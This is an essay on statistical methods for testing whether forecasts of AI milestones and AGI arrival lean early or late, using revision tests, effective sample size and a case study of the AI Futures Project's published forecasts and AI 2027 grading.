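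Alexander's tables are inconsistent about two milestones. The table for 2016 lists AI as having built a 3D model from a video in 2021 and matched people at transcribing speech in 2022, but the table for 2022 lists both milestones as not yet reached. Counting them as reached in both tables would raise the nine-to-none tally to eleven to none. Leaving them out of both would reduce the number of 2016 forecasts that were too late from six to four.

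Some disagreements about whether a milestone has been met depend on how a single word is read. The Python milestone concerned a system "given" only a description of a sorted list and some examples. Models that write code have seen many sorting programs in training. AI had met the milestone by 2021 if "given" refers only to the instructions for the task, but not if it also covers training data.

The word "feasible" causes a more systematic problem, because respondents were estimating when a leading lab could do something if it tried, but Levermore could count only what labs had publicly done. If a lab has no interest in Angry Birds, or keeps a result private, the forecast will look earlier relative to events than it was. Levermore's one-year allowance helps only with tasks that labs attempt.

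Respondents may also have used a stricter standard than the judges. Someone who expected AI to master poker in 2027 may not have known about the 2019 program, or may have thought that winning the World Series of Poker required more than that program had done. In the second case, the forecast and the judge's ruling refer to different achievements, so the gap between them isn't a forecasting error.

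Judges can at least avoid favouring one side by ruling on each milestone before they see its forecast date. Publishing both a strict count and a lenient one would also help. If the two counts point in opposite directions, the evidence can't show whether the forecasts lean early or late.

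## Tests on how a forecast is revised

The tests so far can be used only after some milestones have happened and a judge has ruled that they did. An analyst can avoid both requirements by looking at how a forecaster revises her forecast. Suppose she gives AI a 40% chance of reaching a milestone by 2035, but expects to raise this to 50%, on average, by next year. She already has reason to say 50%, so her 40% is too low and the dates it implies are too late.

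### The average revision should be zero

Let pₜ be the probability that a forecaster gives, at time t, to an event happening by a fixed date. A revision is the change from one forecast to the next. If she uses evidence properly, then

E(pₜ₊₁) = pₜ

where E is the average over everything she might learn in the meantime, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece of news is. This makes her probability a martingale. The rule is also known as conservation of expected evidence.

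To test whether a forecaster leans toward early or late dates, an analyst averages the revisions to her probabilities over many events. If the average is clearly above zero, her earlier probabilities were too low and her dates too late, and if it is clearly below zero, her dates were too early. The test works before the events are resolved, but it can only reveal the part of a lean that she has since learned about.

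The rule applies only to the average revision, so the direction of a revision can still be very predictable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Her probability will almost certainly rise by one point, but the 1% chance that it falls by 99 points makes the average revision zero.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, writes about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but the same arithmetic applies to dates. He noticed that people became more worried when they tried new models such as GPT-4. That makes sense for people who hadn't expected models that good, but he had, and part of him was still surprised. In his example, someone gives an 80% chance to GPT-6 being "scary smart". If it is, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her risk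 estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she says 10% today because GPT-6 still feels remote, her estimates are inconsistent with each other.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. He once estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the necessary AI systems would be developed by then. Together, these estimates implied a risk of only about 8% if the systems were developed, and he realised that he would be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he actually faced such a system.

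The rule also means that a probability has at most a 1/x chance of ever rising to x times its present value. Someone who gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 should think there is at most a 20% chance that she will ever raise that figure to 50%. If she thought the chance was greater, her expected future probability would be above 10%.

### Why the median date moves later without news

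The rule does not apply to median dates. Suppose a milestone has the same chance of happening every year, and the median is ten years away. The yearly chance is then 6.7%, so there is a 93% chance that a year will pass without the milestone. If it does, the median is still ten years away, so the forecaster's median date has moved a year later even though her forecast was unbiased.

| After one year | Chance | Median date | Probability of arrival within the original ten years |
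|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet happened | 93% | One year later | 46% |
| Happened | 7% | None needed | 100% |
| Average | | | 50% |

The same thing happens with any distribution. If a year passes and the forecaster learns only that the event hasn't happened, her new median is the date d at which her original probabilities satisfy

F(d) = (1 + F(1)) / 2

where F(1) is the chance she had given to the first year. The right-hand side is more than one half, so the median moves later. With the lognormal wait used earlier (a median of 4 years and a sigma of 1), it moves by about five months in the first year. A critic who sees a forecaster's date slip by a few months every year has therefore not found a lean.

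Other news can also move the median in a predictable way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that today's methods are enough for human-level AI. If they are, it will arrive between the start of 2028 and the start of 2034, with every date equally likely. Otherwise it will arrive around 2060. Her median is the start of 2033. If she is about to learn whether today's methods are enough, her median will move either two years earlier or 27 years later. The average revision is nearly ten years later, although her forecast is perfectly calibrated. Her probability of arrival by the start of 2034 will move from 60% to either 100% or 0%, and its average revision is zero, as it should be.

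Testing the probability for a fixed date avoids this problem, but only if the analyst includes the milestones that have happened. Suppose a forecaster has 20 milestones like the one in the table. After a year, one or two will probably have happened, and her probability for each of those will have risen by 50 points. Her probability for each of the others will have fallen by 3.6 points. These changes balance on average, but someone who looked only at the outstanding milestones would see every probability fall and wrongly conclude that her forecasts were biased toward early dates.

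### Revisions that follow one another

If a forecaster has used all the evidence she had, her last revision should not help anyone predict the next one. The economist William Nordhaus calls this weak efficiency. A simple way to test it is to fit

rₜ = a + b·rₜ₋₁ + error

where rₜ is the latest revision and rₜ₋₁ the one before it. For a rational forecaster, a and b are both zero.

Suppose some news should raise a forecaster's probability from 30% to 50%, but each month she makes only half of the remaining change. Her revisions are 10 points, 5 points, 2.5 points and so on, each half the one before, so b is 0.5. Until she catches up, her probability is too low and her implied dates are too late. If the news had been discouraging, her dates would have been too early. A positive b therefore indicates an error whose direction depends on the news, while a lasting lean toward early or late dates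 shows up in the average revision.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions, when only about half would have if the forecasts were efficient. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and their consensus, and also found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as they would if they disliked making large, rapid changes.

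People who forecast AI have the same reason to revise slowly. When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, a reader commented on the project's blog that a move from 2027 to 2031 "makes me lose some trust in your forecasting capabilities". A forecaster who wants to keep such readers might spread a four-year revision over several updates, and each update would help predict the next.

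### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin start from the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should also be growing more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by adding up the squared revisions, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%:

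movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end

For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average. The paper's example is someone who watches two coin tosses and gives the probability that both will be heads. Her forecast starts at 25%, so her initial uncertainty is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16.

| Tosses | Her probabilities | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
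| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

She always ends up certain, so her uncertainty falls by 3/16, which is also the average movement of the four equally likely outcomes.

The equality follows from the martingale property. For a single revision, movement minus uncertainty reduction simplifies to (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁). The first factor is known before the revision and the second averages zero, so the product also averages zero. A positive total means that the forecaster tends to drift back toward 50%, usually because she overreacts to new evidence or forgets old evidence. A negative total suggests that she underreacts or clings to her first opinion. A revision from exactly 50% always contributes zero to the total, so it provides no evidence of either bias, which is a problem for anyone who starts from a median date.

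Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who gave nearly 600,000 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. Their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Nordhaus's forecasters, by contrast, were slow to react. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) may explain the difference. It reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters often see both kinds of evidence, so they may revise too much after a product demonstration and too little after a breakthrough.

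Unfortunately, the movement test is almost blind to the fault that matters most here. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who received a long series of clues about events with a 50% chance of happening. One group started at 60% and then handled every clue correctly. Two other groups started at 50% but gave each clue too little or too much weight. With 100 events, the tests found these faults with the following frequency:

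| Fault | Average revision | Correlation of successive revisions | Movement against uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts ten points too high | 52% | 6% | 6% |
| Underreacts to clues | 8% | 14% | 63% |
| Overreacts to clues | 3% | 14% | 62% |

Each test wrongly flags a rational forecaster about 5% of the time, so a detection rate of 6% is no better than chance. Only the test of the average revision can detect a forecaster whose probabilities start too high, and it detects a ten-point error only about half the time. With ten events, no test detected any of the three faults more than 13% of the time.

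Even with a single event, there can be evidence that someone changes her mind too much. If a rational forecaster starts at 50%, the chance that her total movement exceeds 2.69 is less than 5%, whatever kind of news she receives. Eight swings between 20% and 80% would exceed that. No such limit exists for too little movement, because a rational forecaster's probability may fall in tiny steps over many uneventful years.

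No similar limit exists for revisions to dates either. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of revisions to an expected value, however erratic, some pattern of news would make that series almost certain. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, which gives the analyst a scale for judging whether its movements are too large, but a date has no such scale. Medians can also jump after a small change in probability. If a forecaster gives a 51% chance to AI arriving around 2030 and a 49% chance to it arriving around 2060, shifting two percentage points from the earlier date to the later one can move her median by 30 years.

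### The record of Kokotajlo and Lifland

The AI Futures Project has published its members' past medians for artificial general intelligence:

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
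| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough guesses by Lifland, who later estimated what medians Kokotajlo's stated probabilities might imply. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance to machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave a 40% chance to a similar milestone. A revision of ten percentage points therefore appears in the table as a change of 20 years. The 2030 date was for a "point of no return", which may not coincide with the arrival of general intelligence.

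The drift of the median also matters for interpreting the later entries. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. If he had learned nothing in those two years except that general intelligence hadn't arrived, his median would have moved later, so he must have taken the other news as a sign of faster progress. Over the next year, his median moved later by about three and a half years. If the yearly chance of arrival were constant, drift would account for one of those years. He attributed the first part of the change mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between benchmarks and real work, and later said that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

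Converting the dates to probabilities makes the record look much less erratic. In November 2020, Kokotajlo put the chance of reaching the point of no return by 2030 at about 50%. In January 2026, he put the chance of general intelligence by December 2030 at 50%. If the two milestones are close enough to compare, his probability was about the same after more than five years. If it rose to 70% in between, when his median was 2027, the total movement would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, far below the 2.69 needed to call him irrational.

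Lifland's early record is better evidence of bias. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance by 2036, and in July 2022 he raised this to about 20%. By mid-2024 his median for general intelligence was 2035, which put his probability for 2036 above 50%. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50%. This suggests that his 2021 dates were too late, and in 2022 he said that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He also recalls that his 2021 forecast allowed for a tendency among people in AI safety to expect AI too soon, so he may have overcorrected. But one-in-five events are common, and transformative AI and general intelligence may be different milestones.

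### The three revisions of 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons, including new models' strong results and a shorter estimated doubling time for time horizons. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo so much that he also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

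The post's subtitle was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" This is a fair answer to critics who had treated the delays of 2025 as the first of an endless series, and a move of a year and a half against the usual drift does require real new information. But having revised in both directions is weak evidence of balance. A forecaster so biased that each revision has an 80% chance of being later will still move in both directions within five revisions about two times in three.

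The August update was smaller. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030, while Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, said January 2029. From this update on, the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project had added two new methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and was encouraged that they gave Kokotajlo similar dates to the old method. But it concedes that its members may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

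One of Kokotajlo's inputs may show the caution that Nordhaus and Durlauf found. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the extra speed programmers got from AI was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. He had good reason to discount the surveys, since people probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But a forecaster who moves toward his colleagues' opinions will also tend to revise his forecast in steps.

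A much larger revision followed in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November. This was their main reason for moving their forecasts for AI able to replace a company's human researchers to 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

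Such a large surprise suggests that the August dates were too late, or at least that their ranges were too narrow. The revision was less extraordinary. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which implies a little under 20% by the end of 2027. Replacing the researchers as well should be harder, so he probably gave that a lower chance. He now thinks it more likely than not by then. A rational forecaster who started at 20% would have at most a two in five chance of ever making that move, and one who started at 10% would have at most a one in five chance. METR's estimate was also very uncertain. Anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would be unsurprising, so better measurements could reverse some of the change.

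### What a dozen revisions can show

Kokotajlo's forecast dates have moved in long runs. Including the three updates of 2026, he moved them earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. If seven earlier moves and four later ones came in random order, they would form three or fewer runs only 3% of the time. This pattern looks like the slow adjustment Nordhaus found.

The result depends on how the revisions are counted, though. The last three of the later moves, which took the forecast from 2028 to December 2030, came within six months and could be a single change of mind reported in stages. Counting them as one leaves nine revisions and raises the probability to 25%. Some of the later moves could also be drift. Running this test after noticing the pattern overstates the evidence for it.

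Lifland's record is similar to Kokotajlo's, but it doesn't independently confirm the pattern, because the two men see the same evidence and influence each other. Lifland thinks he moved his forecast earlier in mid-2024 at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. The first time in 2025 that Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, he did so because of an argument Lifland had helped to develop.

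Using probabilities for fixed dates would remove the drift, but there would still be too little data. The correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level with ten pairs of successive revisions, and 0.28 with 50 pairs. For the movement test, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across all the forecasts. A ten-point revision adds 0.01, so a forecaster who revised one probability by ten points every quarter would need 75 years to reach that total.

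## How much evidence a run of errors gives

Suppose AI reaches twenty milestones, all before a forecaster's median dates. If her errors were independent, this would be very strong evidence that her dates lean late, because balanced forecasts would miss in the same direction all twenty times only about once in 524,000 tries. But if one unexpected advance brought all twenty milestones forward, she made only one mistake, which can't show a lean by itself.

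### One surprise, many errors

Progress in different areas of AI has common causes. Cheaper computing power brings nearly every milestone closer, and a new training method can do the same. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a recent example. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability (METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and Epoch's general capabilities index), seemingly because of reasoning models. Anyone who hadn't foreseen these models would probably have given dates that were too late for both mathematics and long software tasks.

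Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the general index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first release, so something else may have contributed to it.

One release can also reverse the direction of the errors. In the survey of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI found that before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was about 30% below the eventual score. The median after the announcement was about 10% above it.

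Shared causes produce runs of good forecasts too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in September 2024 forecasting political and economic events of 2025, many of which depend on who wins the US presidential election. A forecaster who assumes one winner has roughly an even chance of looking very accurate on all those questions and beating a more honest forecaster who allowed for both outcomes. Similarly, someone who guessed in 2022 that AI progress would speed up, and was then right about twenty benchmarks, may have made only one good guess.

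### Counting the effective number of forecasts

Score each outcome +1 if the forecast date was too late and −1 if it was too early, then take the average. If each of n scores has variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs of scores is r, the variance of the average is

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For independent forecasts it would be σ²/n. The correlated forecasts are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, which statisticians call the effective sample size:

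effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 32 milestones and r = 0.5, this is 32/16.5, or about two.

| Average correlation r | 20 milestones | 32 milestones | 100 milestones | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 32 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last column is 1/r, the most that any number of milestones can be worth. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives similar limits for dependent sources of information in general.

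The run of twenty errors now looks like much weaker evidence of a lean. Suppose each error is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, and both follow bell curves. At r = 0.5, a balanced forecaster will have all twenty errors on the same side about a quarter of the time. At r = 0.2, this will happen only about 2% of the time, so the run would still be evidence of a lean.

Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a medical trial in which four doctors each recruited 32 patients. Patients of the same doctor tend to resemble one another, and with a correlation of just 0.017, the 128 patients gave only as much information as 84 independent patients would have. The chance of detecting the effect under study fell from the planned 80% to 61%.

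The formula assumes that all the scores have the same variance and are weighted equally. Because r is an average, some pairs can be more correlated than others. But the formula gives only the variance of the average score, so an analyst can't round the effective number to two and run the sign test on two forecasts. The correlation could also be negative. If companies moved researchers from robotics to coding, for example, coding milestones might come early and robotics milestones late, and the effective number of forecasts would be larger than the actual number.

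### Why r is hard to estimate

*The BMJ*'s statistics note *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* (1998) defines this coefficient, r, as the variance between groups divided by the sum of the variances between and within groups. For AI forecasts, each historical period is a group, since a surprise affects most of the forecasts open at the time. An analyst who has scored only the forecasts for 2022 to 2025 has one group, so the variance between groups can't be calculated. If nearly all the forecast dates were too late, the data fit a high r and an unlucky forecaster as well as they fit an r of zero and a forecaster biased toward late dates.

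A few more periods would help, but not much. The *Intraclass Correlation Coefficient Cheat Sheet*, a guide for people planning medical trials, says that estimates from small pilot studies may be unreliable. It also says that r has several definitions for yes-or-no outcomes, so an analyst has to use the one that matches the formula.

It would be a mistake to use a correlation between benchmark scores as r in the formula, because r is the correlation between forecasting errors. Epoch AI ranked AI models by their scores on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings, or 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, which is enough to make the rankings agree. A forecaster who expected that general improvement could still make unrelated errors about each benchmark. The correlation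 does make shared causes more plausible.

An analyst should try several values of r. Evidence for a lean is weak if it disappears at r = 0.1.

### Finding more independent evidence

One remedy is to group the milestones by cause and treat each group as roughly one observation. Suppose 32 milestones fall into four groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups. They count as about seven independent forecasts, compared with about two if all 32 had a correlation of 0.5 with each other. If the correlation between groups is 0.2, they count as about three and a half.

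The analyst has to judge which milestones were missed for the same reason, and this may not be obvious even after the results are known. Open Philanthropy reported no clear common cause behind the biggest misses in the Metaculus tournament.

Forecasts made in different years provide better evidence. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, study the same problem in elections, where a polling error in one state usually appears in others. If a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections, the variance of her measured accuracy is

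σ²(1 − r)/(N × T) + σ²r/T

Adding states shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Only more elections can reduce that one.

For AI, the equivalent of another election is another period with its own surprises. Paleka and colleagues point out that the date of the forecast has to change, as well as the date on which questions resolve. Forecasts made in early 2022 for the ends of 2024 and 2025 would both have missed reasoning models. A forecast made in 2016 for 2019 and one made in 2022 for 2025 don't overlap in this way. Longer forecasts leave fewer separate periods to test. A decade of records holds three three-year periods but only one ten-year period.

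With several periods, an analyst can use a hierarchical model, which divides each error into three parts:

error = standing lean + shock shared by that period + the milestone's own error

Suppose a forecaster gives dates for twenty milestones in each of five periods, and her average PIT values are 0.30, 0.42, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.46. The overall average is 0.416, so her dates seem to lean late. Treating all 100 forecasts as independent gives z = −2.9, and a result at least that extreme would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But the averages differ a good deal between periods, which suggests that milestones in the same period are affected by shared shocks. A t-test on the five averages gives t = −1.9, and a balanced forecaster would get a result at least that extreme about one time in eight.

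A full hierarchical model serves the same purpose when the periods have different numbers of milestones. With only five periods, though, its estimate of the lean toward early or late error depends heavily on the analyst's assumption about the usual size of the shocks.

Adding forecasters is no substitute for adding forecast periods. *Re-examining the rational expectations hypothesis using panel data on multi-period forecasts* (2009) explains that economists can separate shocks to the whole economy from other errors by using surveys that follow many people for years. A thousand people who forecast AI progress in 2025 all faced the same shock. Comparing their forecasts can show who expected faster progress, but not whether the group as a whole tends to forecast too early or too late.

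### How many forecasts a test needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a lean that really exists. Suppose a share q of a forecaster's errors fall on one side in the long run. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, which are the usual standards, the number of independent forecasts needed is about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

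| Share of errors on one side | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

If a forecaster errs in the same direction 65% of the time, that bias would matter to anyone planning around her dates. Detecting it takes about 85 independent forecasts, and with only 20, the sign test detects it about a quarter of the time. Tests that use PIT values need somewhat fewer forecasts, but those forecasts must also be independent.

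If r is above 1/85, or about 0.012, no number of milestones from a single period can give as much evidence as 85 independent ones. At r = 0.2, a period with 32 milestones gives as much evidence as 4.4 independent ones, so the analyst would need about 19 separate periods. At three years each, those periods would cover nearly sixty years of forecasts.

Election forecasts also take a long time to test. Grimmer and colleagues calculate that someone who calls 65% of presidential elections correctly would need 65 elections, or 260 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin.

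### When there is only one event

AGI will arrive at most once, so each forecast of it will produce a single PIT value. That value can be strong evidence against a forecast only if it is very close to 0 or 1. For the lognormal wait used earlier, with a median of 4 years and a sigma of 1, the outcome falls in the most extreme 5% only if AGI arrives within seven months or after more than 28 years. An arrival between those times is compatible with a good forecast, and also with one that is biased by several years.

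One event can still favour one forecaster over another. The likelihood ratio is the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave to it. For an exact date, the analyst uses the heights of the two probability curves at that date. Suppose a second forecaster has the same sigma but a median of 12 years, and AGI arrives after three years. The PIT values are 0.39 for the first forecaster and 0.08 for the second, so neither forecast fails a test at the 5% level. But the first forecaster's curve is 2.5 times as high at three years, so someone who had thought the two equally credible should now give the first a 71% chance of having had the better forecast.

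The 2016 US presidential election produced a much larger ratio. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) lists the chances of winning that four forecasters gave Hillary Clinton on election morning, which ranged from 72% at FiveThirtyEight to 99% at the Princeton Election Consortium. Her defeat favoured FiveThirtyEight over Princeton by 28 to 1, whereas a victory would have favoured Princeton by only 1.4 to 1.

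A similar test for AI is due by 2030. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives forecasts from a 2022 tournament on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Domain experts put the chance at 9%, while superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, put it at 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if Bostrom affirms it, but will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't.

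Shared causes are also a problem when multiplying likelihood ratios from several events. The experts also gave higher probabilities than the other group to the results on three AI benchmarks and to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the four outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If both groups thought that either all four would happen or none would, it would be 3.7 to 1, the ratio for the Olympiad alone. The true figure is probably in between, but calculating it requires knowing the probability each group gave to all four happening.

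A likelihood ratio also can't show that the winner's forecasts are balanced. The better of two forecasts may still be far too late.

### Does a shared surprise excuse the errors?

A forecaster whose dates were all too late may say that nobody could have foreseen the new method. Economists have formalised this defence. *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts* (Keane and Runkle, 1990) examined individual professional forecasters and, unlike most earlier studies, did not reject the hypothesis that they were rational. One of the four reasons it gives is that its test allowed for errors correlated across forecasters, because a test that doesn't allow for them counts the same shock once for every forecaster it surprised.

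Others reply that new methods appear in AI every few years, so a good forecaster should widen her ranges to allow for them. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he recalls that the first year's results were in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. A shared surprise could explain why several scores exceeded the forecasts, but not why the forecasters had thought such high scores so unlikely.

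This reply seems right about the width of the ranges, even if the defence is right about the lean. Suppose the shared and separate parts of the error are equally large, but a forecaster sets her 80% ranges using only the separate part. Her ranges will contain about 64% of outcomes over many periods. In a period with no shared shock, they will contain 80%, so she will seem well calibrated. When the shared shock is two standard deviations from its average, they will contain only about 24%.

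The PIT values help distinguish the two faults. If all twenty are around 0.2, the forecaster had allowed for a surprise of that size, so they are little evidence against her. If all twenty are around 0.01, they may still amount to only one observation, but one to which she gave a 1% chance.

Many people missing the same number is weak evidence of overconfidence, as it was with Carlini's readers. In the survey for 2025, Epoch AI reports that only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges for AI companies' revenue contained the actual figure, compared with 87% of their ranges for the score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The average across the survey's seven numerical questions was about 77%, close to the 80% respondents had claimed, but seven outcomes from one year can't show how accurate their ranges would be in a year with a bigger shock.

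Blaming an error on a surprise also becomes less convincing each time a forecaster does it. If separate surprises make her dates too late in five periods out of five, that is nearly enough for the sign test to show a bias toward late dates.

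## Checking a forecast's components before the main event

Most forecasts of human-level AI rest on claims about nearer-term developments, such as how fast companies add computing power or how well models write code. An analyst can check those claims now. If the forecast includes a dated scenario, the analyst can compare its dates with the actual pace of events. If it uses a forecasting model, the analyst can compare the model's inputs with later data. Both checks can reveal a bias toward early or late dates years before the main event, provided that errors in the components also shift the predicted date of human-level AI.

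### Measuring the pace of events

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because Kokotajlo and colleagues filled it with dated numbers. In February 2026, ten months after publication, two of them scored the numbers for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) converts each number into a "pace of progress". For example, if a company's revenue after ten months has reached the level the scenario gives for month eight, it is progressing at 80% of the scenario's pace.

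| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results by category and concluded that events were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. To rescale the remaining dates, an analyst divides each wait by the pace:

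new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

The scenario has AI fully automating coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Different paces give these dates:

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
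| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. After adjusting for this with their own model, they put the start of this period in mid-2028 and the end in mid-2030.

By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and the AI Futures Project's August update gave a range of 70–90%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo gave this result little weight and moved his own date only one month earlier because of it.

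### Why the pace is a rough number

The result depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions graded in February concerned computing power. Averaging by category, which kept these seven from dominating, gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A figure of 58% implies that AI automates coding in April 2028, and 84% implies May 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they are less sure what a given amount of computing power can achieve than how much companies will have, which is a sensible reason. But an analyst who chose the average after seeing the results could move the date by almost a year.

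The August grading also changed the set of predictions, leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. Leaving out the benchmarks probably raised the pace, since SWE-bench was one of the scenario's clearest misses, while leaving out the computing figures, which were mostly on schedule, may have lowered it. The biggest remaining miss was a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, which had not risen at all. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure. Perhaps it should have, but a team that questions only the measures on which it does badly will overestimate the pace.

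A mistake in the original scenario can have the same effect. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown in a graph released with *AI 2027*, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical run of the model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the same measurements put growth at 104% of the predicted pace.

The hardest measure to grade was "AI software R&D uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software research. Its pace was only 17% of what was predicted, but most of the shortfall came from the starting value. The AI Futures Project explains that it wrote *AI 2027* before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. It later lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the spring. If uplift started about eight months behind and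 then grew as predicted, the right correction is to add eight months to the date for automated coding, which gives the autumn of 2027. Rescaling by 17% would instead delay it until 2035.

The formula doesn't distinguish a late start from slow progress. Even when events really have moved slowly, it projects the same pace forward. If events moved at 65% of the scenario's pace for ten months and then matched it, AI would automate coding in April 2027 rather than December.

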